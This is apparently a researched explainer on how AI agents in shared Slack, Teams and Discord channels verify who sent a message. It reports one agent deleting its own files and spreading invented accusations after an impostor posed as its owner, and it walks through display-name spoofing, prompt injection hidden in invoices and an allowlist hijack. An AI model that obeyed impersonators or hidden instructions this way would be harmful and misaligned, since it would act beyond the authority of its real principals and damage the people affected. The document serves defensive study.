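# Identity, impersonation and permissions of AI agents in shared workplace chat channels

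## What does identity mean for an agent in a chat channel?

An AI agent is a program driven by a language model that reads messages, uses tools and acts over several steps. Companies now add agents to the chat services their staff use, such as Slack, Microsoft Teams and Discord, and members of a channel give an agent a task by mentioning its name. For some tasks, the agent may act outside the chat, such as by changing code, querying a database or moving money. Identity here means the links between a message, the account that posted it, and the person or organisation behind the request.

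At an invented company, the finance staff use a channel called #supplier-payments. Dana is the finance manager and may approve payments of up to £20,000 alone. Omar is a contractor who checks deliveries against orders. An agent called Triage assigns incoming work, and another called Ledger reads invoices and can pay them. A message appears under Dana's name with an instruction for Ledger to pay a supplier's invoice for £18,400.

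Four questions need answers before a payment is made: which account posted the message, who controls that account, whose authority the request rests on, and whether that authority covers the payment. People usually treat all four as one question, "Is it Dana?", which mostly works in an office, but in a chat channel answering one can leave the others open. Much of the checking falls to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that receives chat events, builds the model's input and runs its tool calls.

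### The account and whoever controls it

The name beside a chat message is a display name, which the account holder or an app can often change. The service also gives each account a stable ID, which stays the same when the name changes. On Slack this is a string such as U123ABC456. Slack's *User object*, a reference page for developers, warns that a display name "may change at any time" and recommends using the ID together with the ID of the workspace (one organisation's area of Slack). Slack's *The one about usernames* (2017) says that display names are not unique, and that channels shared between workspaces may contain several people with the same name. Omar's account could therefore carry the name "Dana", and a harness would have to compare IDs rather than names to tell it from Dana's account.

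A matching ID shows which account posted, but not who controls that account. Authentication means checking that a party is who it says it is. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it more exactly as the process by which someone proves possession and control of authenticators, such as a password, bound to an account. Slack does this check when Dana signs in. Ledger takes no part in this check and relies on the result. Someone who sits down at Dana's unlocked laptop can use her signed-in session without proving anything further.

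Programs authenticate too, and another NIST definition of authentication covers "a user, process, or device". A program authenticates with a token, a digital credential it presents to a service to gain access. Tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as the right to post messages. A Slack app starts with no access and, according to Slack, can do only what its scopes allow.

The type of token an app uses determines whose name appears on its posts. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) describes Slack's two main types. A bot token represents the app itself, so Ledger's posts appear under the name Ledger, and the token keeps working after the employee who installed the app has left. A user token lets an app act for a particular member, so a program with Dana's user token posts under Dana's name and can see the channels that Dana can see. Both types can have chat:write,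 the scope for writing messages.

So an assistant that Dana authorised months ago and has since forgotten could have written the payment message, and it would still come from her real account with the right stable ID.

### Authority and its limits

The requester is the person or agent whose message asks for the action. The principal is the person, group or agent whose authority governs the request. When Dana types the message herself, she is both. If she instead asks Triage on Monday to clear the week's small invoices, and on Wednesday Triage tells Ledger to pay one, Triage is the requester and Dana is still the principal. Her authority has passed along a delegation chain from Dana to Triage to Ledger.

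*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, a program keeps its own identity and acts openly as Dana's representative, and a "composite" token can carry information about both of them. Under impersonation, the service at the other end sees only Dana. Both are permitted, possibly with limits on time or scope. This use of "impersonation" is awkward because most writing on agent security uses the word to mean deceiving someone about who is speaking.

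Triage might write "Dana has approved this" in the channel, which may be true but doesn't prove that Dana approved it. Ledger's harness needs an identity binding, which is a checkable link between a message or action, the account it came from, the running agent and the principal behind it. An entry in the company's approval system, made under Dana's login and with the invoice number on it, could supply the missing link to Dana if the harness can look it up. How to build such bindings for agents in general is still unsettled, and Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) sought public comment on the question for NIST in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

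Authorisation is deciding what an authenticated party may do. NIST lists a definition that also covers software, in which access rights are granted or denied to "a user, program, or process". Dana's limit is £20,000, so the £18,400 invoice passes. A £24,000 invoice would fail even if there were no doubt that she typed the request.

What Ledger may do and what a given member of the channel may have Ledger do are separate decisions. Tokens and scopes usually settle only the first. If Ledger reaches the bank through a service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person), the bank checks that account, finds a permitted payer and releases the money without knowing who asked in the chat. With delegated access, where an agent acts with a particular user's permissions, the bank could apply Dana's limit to Dana's request and refuse Omar's.

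None of this proves the payment is safe. Dana may be who she appears to be and be acting within her limit, but the invoice she forwarded could still be forged.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Omar isn't allowed to pay suppliers, but he can post in the channel, and Ledger can pay them. If he asks under his own name and Ledger pays, the controls have failed even though nobody lied about who they are. Ledger has become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that is induced to use it for someone who lacks it.

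The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about a much simpler program at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program was a compiler, which translates source code, and it sat in a directory called SYSX. Its users could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler held the licence, and the output overwrote the billing records.

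The bug is surprisingly hard to find. The compiler could not reject file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to supply them. A special check for BILL would not have been enough either, because SYSX held other sensitive files. The code was correct until somebody granted the compiler its licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both its user and its licence, and had no way to indicate which one a particular write relied on. Tymshare's repair let the compiler choose one authority before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, where a single object both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user with no right to write to BILL could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

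Ledger is in the same position as the compiler because it holds the service account's authority and acts on requests from anyone who posts. If each payment had to carry the requester's authority, the bank would reject Omar's request, just as the write to BILL would have failed if the compiler had used the user's authority.

Unlike the compiler, a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in what the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. In #supplier-payments, an attacker could hide such a line in the invoice, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling Ledger to send the money to a different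 account. The attacker need not be a member of the channel, and Dana's request to pay may be genuine.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Databases can keep commands separate from data, but a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is data, makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not create a firm boundary. This limits what identity checks can do for Ledger. A verified ID on Dana's message confirms which account posted it but does not protect against instructions inside the attached PDF.

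### Four kinds of impersonation

**Impersonating a person to an agent.** Suppose Omar changes his display name to "Dana" and tells the agent Ledger to make a payment. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested this kind of impersonation on Discord with an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects language models to chat services and tools. In the channel where the agent had already dealt with the impostor, it noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the false name and deleted its own memory and configuration files when asked. Ordinary code can fail in the same way. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a connector for the chat service Nextcloud Talk that checked display names against a list of permitted users, so anyone who renamed themselves "alice" passed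 as alice. The developers have since stopped matching users by display name.

**A program can impersonate one agent to another.** For example, it might pose as Triage and tell Ledger that an invoice is cleared. Agents often have weaker proof of identity than people do. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many systems rely on conversational context and role descriptions, both of which an attacker can fake. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) examines systems that identify an agent by its position in a sequence of steps, so whatever process answers at that step counts as the agent. Across 45 recorded runs, agents repeated tool calls after errors without checking that the retry reached the same endpoint. An impostor could have exploited this, but the runs aren't evidence that one did. A chat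 channel is somewhat safer if Ledger's harness checks the stable ID of Triage's account.

**An agent can pass as a person** with everyone's permission. Slack's *Tokens* explains that when a program writes with a user token, the service treats the action "as if by the user themselves". *Trilemma* (2026) reports experiments in a simulated company where each employee has a personal agent that reads and writes Slack through the employee's account, so everything the agent posts appears as the employee. Dana may have agreed to such an arrangement while Omar thinks he is talking to Dana. Ledger would receive the right stable ID, but the company would still have to decide whether an approval written by Dana's assistant counts as Dana's.

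**Someone can impersonate an agent to deceive people.** For example, an impostor might set up an account called "Ledger" and post that a supplier's bank details have changed, hoping that Dana will update them. Slack bars members from using "slackbot" as a first or last name, which protects Slack's own assistant but not a company's agent such as Ledger. Slack's user records include a field that marks bots, so software could detect a human account that had taken the agent's name. The field wouldn't distinguish Ledger from another bot with the same name, which again requires checking the ID.

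### Why a shared channel is harder than a private chat

In a private chat with one user, a harness can settle most questions of identity and permission once. The person who signed in makes the requests, normally on their own authority, and is the only one who reads the replies. In a channel, the requester and the permissions that should apply can change with every message. Everyone in the channel can read the answer, including people who could not have looked up the information themselves.

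Members also contradict each other. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether models can resolve such conflicts by role and authority, such as when a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model and an engineer asks the agent to carry on. In the Discord study, Shapira and colleagues found that agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively. One agent became confused without any attacker involved. It mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare.

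Shared channels with AI agents are already in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced a Slack agent in June, with one Claude per channel that "interacts with everyone". Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that everyone in a channel can see the agent's work and steer it. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* raises the question of whose permissions should apply when several people are steering, and describes giving the agent its own accounts, with access that administrators can set channel by channel.

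In November 2026, Slack counted more than 234,000 live agents created through its partners' apps, though the figure does not separate agents in shared channels from agents that people message privately. Slack does not let guest accounts use agents. If #supplier-payments were on Slack, Omar would need a full member's account to give Ledger instructions, so the field that marks guests would not distinguish him from other members. Agents also instruct one another on Slack. In one of Slack's examples, a triage agent tags Devin, Cognition's coding agent, to ship a software fix, and a human tech lead approves it in the thread.

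## How does an agent learn who sent a message?

Ledger's model cannot directly observe who is typing in #supplier-payments. Slack identifies the account that posted a message and sends a record of the message to Ledger's harness, which turns the record into text for the model. Information about the sender can be lost along the way.

### From the sender to the harness

When Dana types in Slack, the service attributes the message to the account she is signed in to. A program posts by calling a function on Slack's servers. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, the call must include a token and a channel. It has no argument for the sender's user ID, because Slack works out the account from the token. Slack refuses the call if the token is missing, expired, revoked or lacks the right scope, or if the request comes from a network address that isn't allowed.

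Slack then sends an event, a structured record of the message, to apps that have subscribed to messages in that channel and have permission to read them. In the format that Slack's *message event* sets out, the main part of Dana's request would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "message",
  "channel": "C123ABC456",
  "user": "U123ABC456",
  "text": "Ledger, please pay the invoice",
  "ts": "1355517523.000005"
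}
```

The `user` field holds Dana's stable ID, and `ts` is a timestamp that is unique within the channel. Her display name does not appear, so a harness has to look it up to show it. If someone edits the message, the record gains an `edited` field with the editor's ID and the time of the edit. The original text is no longer available, so an agent that rereads the thread later may find a different amount from the one Dana first typed.

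The harness also needs to verify that the event came from Slack. It often receives events at a web address, and anyone who finds that address could send a fake event with Dana's ID. To prevent this, Slack shares a signing secret with each app. For every event, Slack joins a version number, the time and the request body, and uses the secret to compute a code from them (an HMAC, or keyed hash). The harness repeats the calculation and rejects the event if its code differs from Slack's. It should also reject an event whose time is more than five minutes from its own clock, since an attacker may be replaying an old one.

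A matching code shows that Slack sent the event and that nobody changed it on the way, but not who was at Dana's keyboard.

Some harnesses receive events through a relay, which makes the sender's identity less certain. According to OpenClaw's *Slack access control*, OpenClaw treats a user ID as "verified" if it arrives directly from Slack over a connection the harness has authenticated. If a relay forwards the event, the ID is only "asserted", because the harness can authenticate the relay but not the Slack sender. OpenClaw gives asserted senders no administrative authority.

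### Bot tokens and user tokens

A program's post reaches the harness under the app's identity if the program used a bot token (prefix "xoxb-"), and under a member's identity if it used a user token (prefix "xoxp-"). One app can hold both types. Ussery recommends bot tokens for most features, partly because an app built entirely on user tokens breaks when the company deactivates the account of the member who authorised it.

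OpenClaw's *Slack setup* describes a mode in which the agent uses a user token to read and post as the person who authorised it. If Dana turned this mode on, OpenClaw would ignore all message events from her account to stop the agent from answering its own posts. It would also ignore anything Dana types herself, because her messages and the agent's arrive under the same ID.

### A name and picture for each message

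An app can post under Dana's name without her token, because the `chat:write.customize` scope lets an app with a bot token choose a name and picture for each message. According to Slack's *chat:write.customize scope*, the app must also have the ordinary `chat:write` scope. It then includes a `username` in its call, and either an image link or an emoji name for the picture.

Slack states that these messages can "appear to have been created by a user in the conversation", with that user's photo beside them. It asks developers to do this only with the user's permission, in response to an action by the user, and with clear notice in advance. But Slack checks the scope, which the company grants to the app, and the call that posts a message has no field for evidence that Dana agreed to it. An invoice-reminder app with the scope could therefore request a payment from Ledger under Dana's name and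 photo without her knowledge.

The record would still differ from one that Dana's account produced. Based on Slack's sample, it would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "type": "message",
  "subtype": "bot_message",
  "bot_id": "B123ABC456",
  "username": "Dana",
  "text": "Ledger, please pay the invoice",
  "ts": "1503435956.000247"
}
```

The message lacks Dana's user ID, but its `bot_id` identifies the bot that posted it. According to Slack's *bot_message message*, the harness can use that ID to look up the bot's usual name and icon, which the `username` field overrides. Older apps use the `bot_message` subtype, according to the same page, and developers should detect current apps by the `bot_id` and `bot_profile` fields. A harness that checks only the subtype could therefore miss some bots. A reply in Slack's code repository on GitHub confirms that the scope changes the name and icon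 "while the message is still by a bot user".

| Field | Who sets it | What the harness can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| `user` | Slack, from the sender's session or token | Which account posted |
| `bot_id` | Slack, from the app's token | Which app's bot posted |
| `subtype` | Slack | What kind of message it is |
| `edited` | Slack | Who last changed the text, and when |
| `username` | The app, if it has the scope | Which name people see |
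| `text` | The sender | What the sender wrote, including any claim about who they are |

A harness could still mistake the reminder app for Dana if it finds no `user` field and uses `username` instead. Posts made with a user token are harder to catch, because they count as the member's own. Slack describes `bot_id` and `bot_profile` as signs of a bot, so a company that hopes to detect user-token posts with these fields should first test whether they appear in its own workspace's data for those posts.

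The scope also has an ordinary use. OpenClaw suggests it for installations where one Slack app serves several agents, so that each agent can post under its own name and icon. If a company ran both Triage and Ledger this way, people in the channel could easily tell which one was posting. Other software could confirm that the shared app had posted, but because both agents would share a `bot_id`, it would have to rely on the name the app chose to tell them apart. Giving each agent its own Slack app would avoid this, as would signed messages.

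### What the model reads

The harness may have all these fields, but the model receives only what the harness passes on. Sample code in Slack's *Using the Assistant class* fetches up to ten messages from a thread and keeps only a role and text for each. The role is "assistant" if the message has a `bot_id` and "user" if it doesn't. The code also reads the sender's user ID but doesn't pass it to the model.

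Slack wrote this sample for a private thread between one person and one agent, where two roles are enough. In #supplier-payments, the same code would merge Dana and Omar into a single "user". It would also label Triage's messages "assistant", the role it gives to Ledger's own replies. If Triage wrote that an invoice was cleared, Ledger's model could treat that as the result of Ledger's own check.

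Putting the sender's name before each message helps the model follow a conversation, but it does not prove who sent the message. A tutorial from LLM Gateway, which sells software for building on language models, shows a Slack bot that does this in the form "[alice]: ...". Suppose Ledger's harness does the same and the model reads "Dana: pay the invoice". The request could have come from Dana's account, from Omar's account after he changed his display name, or from an app that set its `username` to "Dana". The model cannot tell which, because the harness had the information to distinguish them but passed on only the name and the text.

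Text inside a message can also confuse the model about who sent it. Omar could write a message whose second line begins with "[dana]:", and unless the harness escapes or removes that label, the model may read the line as a separate message from Dana. In the tutorial's code, if the bot can't fetch the thread, it gives the model only the text of the latest message, without the sender's name.

A safer harness checks the ID in ordinary code before the model reads anything. OpenClaw now matches Slack senders by ID by default, and the setting that allows matching by name has "dangerously" in its title. If a verified sender's Slack account is linked to an OpenClaw profile, the harness gives the model the profile's ID and current display name. The harness generates this information for each turn, so the model doesn't have to infer the sender from the message.

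OpenClaw also relies on the harness, rather than the model's judgement, to authorize privileged actions. When a linked administrator asks the agent to assign a work session to them, the harness checks the link and the person's role again before each privileged action. If another administrator removes that person's access in the meantime, the request no longer authorizes those actions, and the person has to send a new one.

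Messages from other bots go through further checks. By default, OpenClaw accepts them in a channel only if the channel's list of permitted users names the sending bot, or if one of the agent's listed owners is currently a member of the channel. If OpenClaw can't look up the members, it drops the message. An administrator can also stop bots from triggering the agent. Even then, the agent may read earlier bot messages in the channel as background when a person asks it for something, so an app that can't give Ledger instructions directly might still get its text read by Ledger's model.

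A Slack user ID also doesn't identify a person in other systems, such as a bank or a code repository, so a harness has to link the ID to an account in the other system before it can apply that person's permissions there. Anthropic says that when someone sends Claude a direct message, Claude reads their email address from Slack and looks for a Claude account with the same address. The person doesn't have to link the accounts by hand, but this method relies on the email addresses in both systems being correct.

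### How Discord and Teams differ

A Discord message record contains an `author` with a stable ID and a username that can change. Programs can post through a bot account or through a webhook, a web address that accepts messages for a channel. According to Discord's *Webhook Resource*, webhooks "do not require a bot user or authentication to use". The address contains a secret token, so anyone who obtains the address can post and choose a new name and picture for every message.

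Creating a Discord webhook requires a special permission in the community. Discord rejects new webhooks with "clyde" or "discord" in their names, but a webhook can still be named "Dana" or "Ledger". This is a lower barrier than on Slack, where an app needs the chat:write.customize permission to change its name from one message to the next.

Discord's *Message Resource* says that the `author` of a webhook message isn't a real user. The ID in that field belongs to the webhook, and the record has a separate `webhook_id`. A harness will therefore reject a webhook message sent under Dana's name if it compares the author's ID with Dana's, but not if it reads only the username.

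When someone uses a bot's command, Discord also records that user with the bot's response, which could help with delegation. If Dana ran one of Triage's commands, Ledger's harness could use this record to confirm that she had prompted the reply, but not that she agreed with what Triage wrote.

When someone forwards a message, Discord makes its own copy of the text, which that person cannot forge, but the copy leaves out the original author. If Omar forwarded an approval from Dana, the harness would have to look up the original message by its ID to see who wrote it.

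Microsoft Teams sends each message as a structured record to a single web address for the bot (Microsoft, *Build conversational capability*). Hadtrath (2021) posted a record on Microsoft's support forum, in *How to get team aadObjectId from payload sent to webhook*, that shows the sender's ID in `from.id` and a name in `from.name`. Microsoft explains in its documentation for an older developer kit that this ID is encrypted and unique to each bot. Ledger could use it to recognise Dana from one message to the next, but Triage would have a different ID for her, so the two agents could not compare these IDs to confirm that they meant the same person. The record also includes a tenant ID for the sender's organisation, which could help an agent distinguish Dana from an outside guest with the same name.

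### Forged names in Teams

Until recently, attackers could change some of the names that Teams showed to people. In *Exploiting Microsoft Teams*, Charikov and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point reported four flaws that both employees and outside guests could exploit.

One flaw let a sender fake the name shown in a notification. When someone sent a message, their copy of Teams put their name in a field of the request called `imdisplayname`. The researchers changed this field before sending the request, and the recipient got a notification that appeared to come from someone else, such as the chief executive. The researchers also found that a malicious bot or webhook could supply false sender details, which Teams displayed as if a trusted user had written the message.

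Another flaw let people edit messages without the usual "Edited" label. The sender's software supplied each message's ID, and if it posted new text with the ID of an old message, Teams replaced the old text. The sender could therefore change a request after colleagues had read it.

The other two flaws involved private chats and calls. The researchers found that the Teams function for changing a group chat's topic also worked on chats between two people. An attacker could give the chat another person's name, and both participants would see it. In calls, the caller's software supplied the name shown on the recipient's screen, so an attacker could enter any name.

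Charikov and Vanunu reported the flaws to Microsoft on 23 March 2024. Microsoft fixed the hidden edits on 8 May 2024, the private chat names on 31 July and the notifications on 13 September. It did not fix the caller names until October 2025, about 19 months after the report. Users did not have to do anything.

Only the notification flaw has a public vulnerability number, CVE-2024-38197. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38197* (2024), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 and lists only the iPhone version of Teams as affected. GCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2024-38197*, classes the flaw as a user interface that misrepresents critical information. Charikov and Vanunu worked mostly on the web version and argue that their attack had a greater impact than Microsoft's original description suggested.

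These tests examined what people saw on their screens, so they don't show that a harness checking `from.id` would have accepted a false sender. But an attacker could have reached an agent by deceiving a person first. If Dana had received a forged notification from the chief executive and then told Ledger to pay, Ledger would have received the request from her real account, with the correct ID.

### Who decides which messages the agent obeys?

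Even when an agent can reliably identify a sender, someone still has to decide whether it should follow that person's instructions. Slack has stated that this decision is not its job in code channels, which it creates for coding agents and the people working with them. When GitHub (2026) brought its Copilot agent to these channels in August, it described them as "a new type of channel designed for agents".

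Slack describes a code channel as an ordinary channel with some extra information attached, such as which agent is working there and who started the session. Anyone in the channel can post, and Slack says it "does not decide who may talk to the agent". The agent receives messages through the same events as any other app.

Slack controls access to the channel instead. A company's administrators decide which agents to install and which scopes to grant them. The usual membership rules determine who can read and post. A code channel opened from a private channel is also private, unless the agent or user chooses otherwise. Nobody can open one from a channel shared with another organisation.

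Slack also controls which program can act as the channel's agent. Only the assigned bot can use the functions that publish its plans and code changes as tabs or show whether it is working. Human members cannot change the agent's status information. Slack has no similar control over who may give the agent work.

The agent's provider, which may be an outside company or the customer itself, is responsible for deciding whether the agent acts on a message. According to Slack, that decision depends on the provider's own authorisation rules and on the sender's permissions in the system that stores the code. For example, Slack doesn't know whether an engineer may merge a change into the main version of a program, so the agent has to find out.

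Slack argues that this saves administrators from managing two sets of access controls. But a company with agents from several providers can't assume they all follow the same rules, even in the same channel. In #supplier-payments, Slack would deliver Omar's request to Ledger just as it delivers Dana's, so Ledger's provider would have to make sure Ledger refused Omar's.

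## How easily are agents fooled about who is speaking?

Some installations leave the model to judge from the conversation whether the right person is asking. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues studied agents set up this way on Discord. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents built on OpenClaw. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account, files that stored its memory, and a shell for running commands. Each also had an owner, who set it up and controlled it. Everyone else was a non-owner but could still message the agents.

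The researchers ran these agents with fewer restrictions than OpenClaw recommends. OpenClaw advises that its agents are not meant for several users, and that untrusted people should not reach them through services like Discord. The researchers also lifted the default limits on tools and let each agent edit any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. A careful company would restrict its agents more, but putting an agent in a busy channel would still let many people talk to it.

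### The same name in a new channel

The display-name attack that succeeded in a private channel is Case Study 8. The agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, stopped cooperating with that account and said such requests should go to Chris. The non-owner then changed their display name to "Chris". This failed in the original channel, where Ash compared user IDs, but worked in a new private channel.

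There, Ash complied with a request to shut down the system and delete its own files, including records of its dealings with people. The attacker also renamed Ash and added instructions that reassigned administrative access.

Discord gives an account the same ID in every channel, so the impostor's ID was still evidence of the impersonation. Earlier messages in the original channel showed that ID under a different name. But Ash could not see those messages or its own warnings about the account from the new channel, so it had nothing to compare the ID with. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash judged who its owner was mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation.

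This makes Ash's earlier refusal less reassuring. Ash seems to have recognised an account that had already caused trouble, which is easier than confirming that an account belongs to Chris. If the attacker had used Chris's name from the start and asked for nothing suspicious at first, Ash might have had no mismatch to notice. Ledger could have the same problem if Omar renamed himself "Dana" and sent it a private message. Even daily contact with the real Dana in #supplier-payments would help Ledger only if the harness carried her ID over to the new conversation.

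Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID, as well as the name, in the agent's instructions. Ash could then have compared a sender's ID with its owner's in any Discord channel. The researchers call this a partial fix, because an agent that also works through email or other services needs a reliable identifier for its owner on each of them. Ash could also rewrite its own instructions, so an attacker could have persuaded it to replace the ID. A company should therefore store the owner's ID somewhere the model cannot change it.

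The study does not show how often this attack works. Several researchers tried and failed to pose as the owner before one of them found the private-channel method, and the team did not document every failed attempt. The team aimed to establish that serious failures could happen, which requires only one example.

The method worked again on 19 February, after the two-week period, when Natalie Shapira posed as Chris and told Ash about an invented emergency that included accusations against a named person. She asked Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list and others. It also tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account was temporarily suspended. Shapira soon heard from several people who had received the message.

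Other false claims of authority failed. One researcher sent an agent fake configuration commands and tags meant to switch off its safety rules. The agent rejected more than 14 variations and said that fake tags don't give anyone authority.

### Asking a stolen account whether it has been stolen

In Case Study 15, two other agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an impostor. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher named Andy. Another researcher, Gabriele, emailed them from his personal address and claimed to be Andy. He wrote that someone had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts, and asked the agents to ignore the "fake Andy" until he recovered the accounts. Both agents refused immediately and identified the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people (or here, agents) into giving up access.

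Both agents were right, but their check was unsound. They asked for confirmation on Discord and accepted the reply from Andy's account, "I am still me, your creator," as proof. The email had claimed that someone else controlled that account, and anyone who had taken it over would have sent much the same reply.

A check is useful only if its result is more likely under one explanation than under the other. Here, the relevant ratio is

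P(the account confirms | Andy controls it) / P(the account confirms | a thief controls it)

and it is close to 1. The reply should therefore have left the agents about as confident as they were before they asked. They did have reasons to doubt the email, including the unfamiliar address and the urgent request to distrust an established contact. Those reasons justified caution, but the reply on Discord added almost nothing to them.

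Doug and Mira also reassured each other, and one praised the other for catching the attempt too. Since both relied on Andy's Discord ID, their agreement was not an independent check. A company that asks Triage to confirm Ledger's judgement would gain little if both agents looked at the same account.

Gabriele then offered other evidence, including a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." This was a good reason to refuse, but the same reasoning would have shut out the real Andy if he had lost his accounts. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents often cannot reach a trusted third party outside the services that may have been compromised. A company could arrange such a contact in advance. For example, if Dana reported a stolen account, Ledger could stop payments until IT staff had confirmed her identity in person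 and ended her old sessions.

The agents ran on different models and faced different attacks, so the contrast with Ash does not show that one model is better at spotting impostors. Gabriele wrote from a strange address and contradicted an account the agents already trusted, whereas the false Chris in the private channel contradicted nothing that Ash could see.

### When the allowlist trusts the wrong account

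A harness can make this judgement instead of the model by using an allowlist, which names the accounts whose messages the agent will accept. In OpenClaw, the setting is called `allowFrom`. The allowlist works only if the harness matches people by ID, but in June 2026 public vulnerability records described several OpenClaw connectors that could match them by display name instead.

Philip Garabandic, a security engineer, found the problem in the connectors for Slack, Discord, Microsoft Teams, Matrix (an open chat system) and Zalo (a Vietnamese messaging app). According to IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026), he used an AI tool that analyzed OpenClaw's past vulnerabilities and searched for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. OpenClaw had already fixed one such mistake in its Telegram connector.

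VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* describes how a listed name could end up attached to the wrong account, even in a connector that checked IDs on each message. Applied to #supplier-payments, the attack would run as follows:

1. An administrator writes "dana" in the allowlist instead of Dana's user ID.
2. Omar changes his display name to "dana" and waits for the harness to restart.
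3. As it starts, the harness looks for an account called "dana", finds Omar's and stores his ID as the permitted one.
4. Omar asks Ledger for a payment. The harness compares his ID with the stored one, and they match.

The comparison in the last step works correctly, but the harness had already made the mistake of using a name anyone could copy to decide which ID to trust. If Omar then restored his old display name, the harness could still accept him because it had stored his ID. Dana might lose her access or end up sharing it with him.

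SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* gives a simpler account of the Slack flaw. In its demonstration, the allowlist contains "alice", the attacker takes that display name and messages the agent, and OpenClaw finds the name in the list. Under this account, the attacker does not need to wait for a restart. The official advisory is compatible with both accounts, since it says that the allowlist "could bind to mutable display names" and that an account could match an entry through its display details. In either case, the attacker needs an ordinary account in the workspace and a name from the list. Most employees could easily guess that the finance manager's name was on Ledger's list.

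The Slack flaw is CVE-2026-53823. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates its severity as high, at 8.6 out of 10 under the CVSS 4.0 scoring system. The score is based on a simple attack that works over a network, needs only a low level of access, requires nothing from the victim and seriously damages the confidentiality and integrity of data. The actual damage depends on what the agent can do. A stranger who controlled an agent that only summarises meetings could do much less than one who controlled Ledger.

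OpenClaw fixed the Slack and Zalo connectors in version 2026.5.3. It fixed the Discord flaw, CVE-2026-53849, in version 2026.5.7, according to NVD (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database. The same version fixed the Matrix connector, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) gives the Discord flaw the same score of 8.6, or 8.1 under the older version of the scoring system.

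These records do not show that anyone used the flaws against a real company. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation of the Slack flaw as of 15 June 2026, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-53823* (2026). CISA had also listed none for the Matrix flaw two days earlier.

OpenClaw now matches IDs by default, but it still looks up allowlist entries when it starts and when someone changes the access policy. Administrators who list names therefore rely on that lookup to find the right person, and can avoid this by listing IDs instead.

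A more capable model would not have fixed these flaws, because the harness wrongly accepted the sender before the model received the message. The model might still have refused an outrageous request, but if Omar asked for an ordinary payment, it would have had little reason to question the sender.

OpenClaw repeated the same mistake partly because each of its 15 chat connectors had its own code for checking senders. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* examined 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, before the records for these flaws appeared. It classed 119 of them, about a quarter, as problems with how messages enter the system. The recurring cause was the use of changeable names to decide who had access. The number of advisories does not measure how often attackers got in, because it partly reflects how closely researchers were looking at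 a newly popular project.

A harness can also confuse names that aren't identical. GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026) describes an earlier Discord flaw in which OpenClaw simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could become the same text. If the rule ignored capitals and punctuation, for instance, the harness would treat "Dana.K" and "danak" as the same name.

### Claims of authority in controlled tests

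Researchers have to repeat the same kind of attack many times to estimate how often impersonation works. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this in simulated workplaces in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, each with a team of four agents that had different jobs. The full benchmark contains 300 attacks of six types and 100 harmless tasks.

Fifty of the attacks used impersonation, ten in each workplace. The attacker attributed a harmful request to someone with authority by adding a phrase such as "As requested by the admin...". An attack succeeded if it led an agent to use the tool that would cause the harm. The tools only simulated their effects. One, for example, returned a message confirming a social media post but didn't post anything.

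The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested three ways of sharing work among the agents, taken from AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents. The table gives impersonation success rates, with averages across the ten models.

| How the agents worked together | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead agent assigned each step | 78% | 44% (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) | 90% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
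| The agents took turns in a fixed order | 80% | 40% (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) | 98% (GPT-4o-mini) |
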